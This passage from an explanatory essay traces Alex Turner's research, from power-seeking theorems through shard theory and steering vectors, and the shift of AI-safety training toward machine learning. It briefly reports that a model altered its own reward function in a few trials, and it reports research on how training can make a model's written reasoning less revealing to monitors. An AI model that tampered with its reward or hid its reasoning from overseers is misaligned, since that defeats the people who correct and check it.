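Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward can't become its main motive. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

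As evidence, he cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result is reassuring about tampering, but a system could also choose ordinary actions to get reward, and Turner admits that nobody has a reliable test for that motive. His claim that reward isn't a system's goal by definition is therefore better supported than his forecast about what goals systems will have.

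The theorems remain correct, and people still discuss them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates them in detail, including how they define "most" by counting rearrangements.

### Shard theory and the decision to switch

In 2022 Turner and Pope developed shard theory as an alternative to the idea of a single fixed goal. They proposed that people and trained AI systems have many goals, or "shards", each active in certain situations. Someone's concern for their friend Bill, for instance, probably formed mostly while Bill was around, so it should be strongest when Bill is in sight. To predict how a person will behave when they see their mother again, one would ask which shards the meeting will activate.

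They stated the theory in words, and Turner later wished he had set out its claims as neat propositions, which are easier to criticise. He also thought a formal version was possible and hoped to supervise work on one, so he had not turned against mathematics.

But at the end of 2022, he switched to empirical work. He said this was because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference, because he was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and because Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2021 theorem, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, so that they would ask how he had done it and he could tell them about shard theory.

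Two of these reasons concern arguing online, and the other depends heavily on timing, since he had expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive. None is a complaint about the mathematics he had studied.

### Steering a mouse and a language model

Turner's first experiments, with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, used a network that other researchers had already trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The three ran it on a maze with the cheese in place and on the same maze without the cheese. Each time they recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes between input and output, at one layer. The "cheese vector" is the difference:

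cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector while the network was running on the maze with the cheese. Before the subtraction, the network's action probabilities pulled the mouse partly towards the cheese and partly towards the right-hand side of the maze. Afterwards, the mouse went right, away from the cheese.

On the maze it came from, the subtraction restores the activations the network would have had without any cheese, so this result alone is not very surprising. More strikingly, when the team set a single activation about halfway through the network to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They had expected to find several goals that depended on the situation, and they concluded that they had found them.

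The power-seeking theorems could not have predicted any of this, because they concern which actions earn the most reward and leave out how a network works inside. Shard theory did suggest what to look for. But the network was small and navigated mazes, so it is weak evidence about the motives of a large language model.

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60 per cent chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his trainees soon tried it on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They recorded its activations on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activations while it wrote other text. This changed the topic or sentiment of the text with no further training. In later tests on newer models, the method matched or beat the best existing techniques at turning negative text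 positive and making text less toxic, while the models' performance on unrelated tasks held up.

The term "steering vector" was already in use, but Turner did much to popularise the method, and dozens of papers followed in 2023 and 2024. That supports his forecast, though "a big deal" is vague. But when Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use the technique at Google DeepMind to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's language model, they got a negative result.

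How much Turner's theoretical training contributed is unclear. Subtracting one list of numbers from another takes only basic linear algebra, and the theory that guided the search was expressed in words rather than mathematics. His years of proofs may have made him quicker to think of activations as vectors, but he had no way to test what he would have done without them.

Turner said that when he wrote about reward in 2022, he didn't yet deeply understand language models and was most comfortable imagining a robot that learns from a reward button. He thought he would probably have seen the flaw in his argument if he had understood how language models learn from text. Working with these models was a more direct way to learn this than proving another theorem.

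### Since 2023

By November 2023 Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and was supervising newcomers through the training programme MATS. He advised people who wanted to get into alignment to consider applying to work with him through MATS, but he didn't list subjects to study. The projects he was proudest of supervising were experimental. In one, his trainees confined what a network learned about a chosen topic to one part of the network so that they could later remove it.

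His 2025 paper on consistency training addressed a common weakness of language models, which is that irrelevant details in a prompt can change their answers. A model that can add 2 and 2 may give the wrong answer if the prompt also claims that a maths expert usually picks it. Turner and his colleagues had the model answer the plain question, then trained it to respond the same way with the misleading hint included. One version of the method trains the model to match its original answers. The other, which they introduced, trains it to match its original internal activations by penalising the squared differences between the activations on the two prompts. Both made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust, and because the model supplies its own examples, the training data doesn't go out of date. The mathematics is much simpler than in the power-seeking papers.

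Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explained that he had campaigned inside the company for months to stop it from supplying its AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Google agreed to do so. In a longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he added that he expected a classified military data centre to have, by default, nobody trained to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading this reasoning is one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model. Turner had recently supervised a study of how training can make the reasoning less revealing, even when the training judges only the model's final answers.

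Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and became an independent alignment researcher. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he estimated at a summit in New Delhi on October 23, 2026, that AI has a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. He asked the leading companies to slow their largest training runs to give safety researchers more time.

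## How training for newcomers moved towards machine learning

In March 2019, about a year after Turner began his reading, MIRI stopped sending newcomers straight to the textbook list he was using. It added a note at the top of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, saying it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. It now advised people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply to its workshops on AI risk and for its engineering jobs. Applicants did not need to be familiar with its research.

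### MIRI's new advice

The guide had already moved towards machine learning. Soares left the subject out in 2014, but MIRI took on a second research agenda, about machine-learning systems, in 2016. By 2019 the guide included a statistics textbook, a theoretical introduction to machine learning and Andrew Ng's popular online course. By late 2019 MIRI was also paying people to study machine learning. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked there, managed a programme of three-month study grants intended to help people move into AI safety.

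MIRI still recommended mathematics to people who wanted to work on agent foundations, but it now suggested that they start with an introduction to the research and follow its references. For practice, it pointed them to exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, one of its researchers. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and the announcement changes the probability to f(p). The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, such a p always exists, because f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p. An agent that reasons about a world containing itself faces the same circularity, which is one reason fixed-point theorems matter in agent foundations.

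Garrabrant had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less helpful. In 2021, Turner similarly decided that most of a textbook's benefit comes from a minority of its contents.

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which the 2019 note also recommended, went further and rejected the idea of "study, then contribute". There is always more to learn, and it is hard to know in advance how much is enough, so people who think this way can hesitate for ever or rely too much on existing authorities. The guide advised readers to list what confused them, pick the most interesting question and keep restating it until it became a claim that was definitely true or false, going back to papers and proofs when the question required it. It also advised them to work out what they would need to know to solve the whole problem, and to write down their ideas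 even if they were sure the first five were wrong.

Daniel Filan suggested a very similar exercise to Turner a few months later. Turner put it off, and in doing so followed MIRI's old advice more closely than MIRI itself did.

### Learning mathematics only when a problem needs it

Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion from a student's perspective. He had studied computability theory, set theory and type theory in depth, hoping they would someday give him insight into AI safety, but in 2019 he argued that this had been the wrong approach. He proposed "lazy" learning instead, using a programming term for computing a value only when it is needed. A student would start with current research and learn a piece of mathematics when they needed it to understand something important.

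Barnett's main argument was that it takes years to become proficient in the foundations of mathematics, and a student could spend those years reading research on AI safety. Lazy learning also shows which subjects are useful, because those keep turning up. He thought the mathematics used in machine learning had changed little over the years, so he did not expect the foundational subjects to become relevant to it soon. He also found lazy learning more motivating because it felt less like homework.

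He also set out the case for foundations. Without them, a student may not notice what they are missing and may think vaguely about AI. And if advanced AI was decades off, basic mathematics was safer to study than whatever machine-learning papers used at the time. This last argument is much weaker than it was in 2019, because language models have progressed rapidly with the methods Barnett wanted to study first.

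One person who replied was sympathetic but thought newcomers still needed deep experience of writing proofs, such as graduate-level algebra or topology provides. They could skip category theory, differential equations or even multivariate calculus, because fluency with proofs would let them learn other mathematics as needed. This fits Turner's experience, since he kept his skill with proofs after forgetting most of the theorems. But newcomers have to practise proofs on some subject, so the advice saves less time than it seems to.

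Another reader warned Barnett about motivated reasoning. Someone who finds mathematics hard may persuade themselves that they can do the hard part later, and then never do it. Barnett accepted the risk but said his argument would hold even for a student who could learn anything. "You never know, it might be useful" can justify studying any subject, and he thought the right test was whether a subject was the most useful thing to learn next. That seems correct, though the test is hard to apply to a subject one hasn't studied yet.

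### Garrabrant's defence of the list

In September 2021 someone asked whether MIRI's list was still enough preparation for its newer research, which included several mathematical frameworks for describing agents. Garrabrant, who had read hardly any of the books himself, answered that MIRI hadn't really updated the list since before he joined in 2015.

Garrabrant still defended the thinking behind it. He thought that anyone who wants a philosophically solid, reductionist understanding of something (one that explains it in terms of simpler parts) should probably start with mathematics. In a field that has not yet settled on its methods, he thought they should prefer breadth and foundations. If they want to understand the mind, they might pay somewhat more attention to logic, probability, optimisation and algorithms. This advice was for people who want that kind of understanding, and he said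 it had little to do with MIRI as such.

Garrabrant was much less encouraging about the list as a way to get hired, a route Soares had been more hopeful about. He said that anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job should talk to someone at MIRI first. He recommended the mathematics to people who would still want to understand minds if MIRI announced the next day that it was switching to work on global poverty.

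According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and since then it has concentrated on warning the public and governments about superintelligent AI. In 2024 MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now has a communications team and a governance team, and supports only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. In *Announcing*, William Brewer and Peter Barnett (2025) offered an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies matters such as how an international agreement could monitor the chips used to train AI.

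The guide is still online, but in June 2022 MIRI added a second note saying that it was hiring less and no longer running the workshops it had recommended in 2019. MIRI referred further questions to Shlegeris, who had by then moved to Redwood Research, another research organisation. Readers can still learn plenty of sound mathematics from the guide, but the job it was meant to lead to has mostly gone.

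### Three routes through machine learning

A software engineer who joined the MATS programme, where Turner later became a mentor, described how the older ideal of studying mathematics could still mislead people. He spent much of his time there trying to improve his mathematics, among colleagues who wanted to solve the whole alignment problem. He later thought this was a mistake, because he was never going to match people with pure mathematics degrees and was neglecting what he was good at.

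When he moved on to studying the insides of neural networks, the linear algebra he had learned was useful, although he thought his textbook had been far more rigorous than he needed. That research didn't suit him either. He did better doing engineering tasks for a stronger researcher, and the British government's AI task force eventually hired him. His story is better evidence for working from one's strengths than for studying any particular subject.

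Newcomers can now begin with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course taken over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then meet about eight others online for a two-hour discussion led by someone who knows the field. They cover how companies train models to behave as intended, and how to examine a model's internal workings, test it for dangerous behaviour, and limit the damage if it can't be trusted. Participants need only a basic idea of how language models are trained, which BlueDot teaches in two hours. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, and it says hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. Graduates can go on to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project* and apply for a grant if they need computing power.

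ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is closer to what Turner was trying to do alone, though the content is very different. Its eighth course ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. Participants program in pairs. In an optional first week, they learn how neural networks work and build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. They then spend a week on the internal workings of language models, including a topic closely related to Turner's steering vectors. After a week on reinforcement learning and another on testing language models, they finish with a project of their own.

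ARENA reported that 571 people applied and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one. ARENA's previous course, held that January, had about 370 applications and 29 participants. Applicants take a coding test, and the organisers look particularly for skill in Python.

The participants rated their own skill at building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent at 2.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.6 after it. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. These are their impressions on the last day, and ARENA has no measurements of what they remember months later, which is where Turner's self-teaching failed. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed.

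By the end of the course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about directly because they attended. The count of six jobs therefore overstates the course's effect on hiring, though five weeks is a short time to find work.

MATS puts people straight into research. Its Summer 2026 programme was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each fellow works full time on a project for 10 to 12 weeks, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, writes a research plan midway through and presents the results at a symposium. Some then stay for another 6 to 12 months. In 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year, and by August it had trained over 630 researchers, according to MATS.

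MATS says that 75 per cent of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It accepts about one in 18 applicants, so many participants might have found such work anyway.

In 2025 survey results from MATS, 32 fellows said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The fellows who answered were probably the more successful ones. Even so, their answers point to a limit of working through a reading list, which can fill out a résumé but doesn't provide a reference from a mentor.

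### How much mathematics selectors look for

The scoring system that MATS used for its summer 2026 programme gives an unusually exact picture of what one major route rewards. About 2,200 people applied. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, language models graded the applications on this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

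technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore made up 7 per cent of the total (0.35 × 0.20), compared with 17.5 per cent for machine-learning engineering. MATS also reduced the research mark if an applicant's experience was far from the work they were applying to do, multiplying it by 0.6 in the most distant cases. A mathematician with full marks for research but no relevant experience could lose 20 points out of 100 this way, nearly three times the 7 points available for mathematics.

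Roughly the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors, many of whom work for the organisations that hire alignment researchers. But the weights are a training programme's, not an employer's, and they apply only to experimental work. MATS also doesn't require a machine-learning background. For its winter 2027 programme, it invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience who could show strong reasoning and research potential.

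There are few jobs for all these people to move into. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well. That description is broad enough to include policy work, so technical researchers are only part of the total, and theorists are a smaller part.

### The case for studying widely

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of agents, made the fullest case for continuing to study many subjects. His *Study Guide* (2021) recommends programming, physics, linear algebra, probability, economics, biology, control theory and more. He argues that if the tools already used in alignment were good enough, someone would have solved the problem, so researchers should collect tools from many fields without knowing beforehand which will help. He traced his own main ideas about agents to many different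 places.

Wentworth worries less than Turner did about forgetting. A person who first encounters a subject learns which questions it helps answer and what tools it has, and so at least knows what to look up later. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. Turner's lasting grasp of real analysis suggests that this practice would have helped him with the other subjects he studied.

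Wentworth advises people to skip only a few courses, and the core analysis courses are among them. He thinks they are mostly useless apart from the practice in writing proofs, which he considers essential but would rather people got elsewhere. Turner needed analysis for his power-seeking theorems, so even two people who favour theory can disagree about which mathematics matters. Wentworth says the guide reflects his own path and suits people who want to do similar work, and that it isn't for anyone already struggling with a normal course load.

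He also wants theorists to have hands-on experience of machine learning, but complains that many introductions just teach students to operate "magic black-boxes", which he considers basically useless for theoretical work. He tells students to look for a course in which they build as much as possible themselves. ARENA's day of building GPT-2 seems to meet that requirement.

Another critic, an engineer with ten years' experience, thought that even building simple networks was a poor use of a theorist's time, and that people could learn more about complex systems by reading about others' failures. Someone replied that software allows very quick experiments, which make it harder to stay wrong. Turner's mistake about reward and language models supports this reply.

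### Theory programmes in 2026

MATS runs a theory track alongside its empirical one, on the grounds that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety. It asks theory applicants for "serious mathematical maturity" and fluency in formal reasoning, and gives proofs, probability and type theory as examples. Type theory was one of the subjects Barnett regretted studying.

Some of the projects continue the work that MIRI's list prepared people for. One studies when a learning system with limited computing power should come to trust another, a question related to the old puzzle about an AI system that rewrites its own code. The mentor says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone with excellent mathematical skill but no philosophical skill could still be acceptable, but might struggle to see which assumptions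 and theorems are useful.

Other projects apply mathematics to real neural networks. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants people with a strong mathematical background to help explain how these networks produce their behaviour. Another group studies how an AI system could prove that its answers are correct, and often pairs a theorem with an experiment. Newcomers to projects like these need training in both mathematics and machine learning.

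AI systems have also begun to do some of the mathematics. In 2026 MIRI published a memo about an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own. If models can find proofs, there is less reason to spend years learning to find them by hand. But someone still has to decide what is worth proving and whether the assumptions describe a real system. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work. Turner's theorems went wrong at that step, though the proofs were correct. People have usually learned to judge assumptions by working through many proofs, and it is not obvious how else they would learn to do this.

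### Turner's part in the change

The move towards machine learning began before Turner joined it. MIRI changed its advice in March 2019 and was paying for machine-learning study by the end of that year, while he was still reading textbooks and proving theorems. He published his criticism of how he had studied in 2021 and turned to experiments at the end of 2022. Later, as a MATS mentor, he helped train people in the newer style.

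The clearest sign of Turner's influence on what other people studied involves mathematics, not machine learning. In May 2022, Udell began publishing *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022) on his own reading, drawing on MIRI's old guide and Wentworth's plan. He named the mathematics blogging of Turner, Soares and Zack Davis as an inspiration. The first book he covered was Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*.
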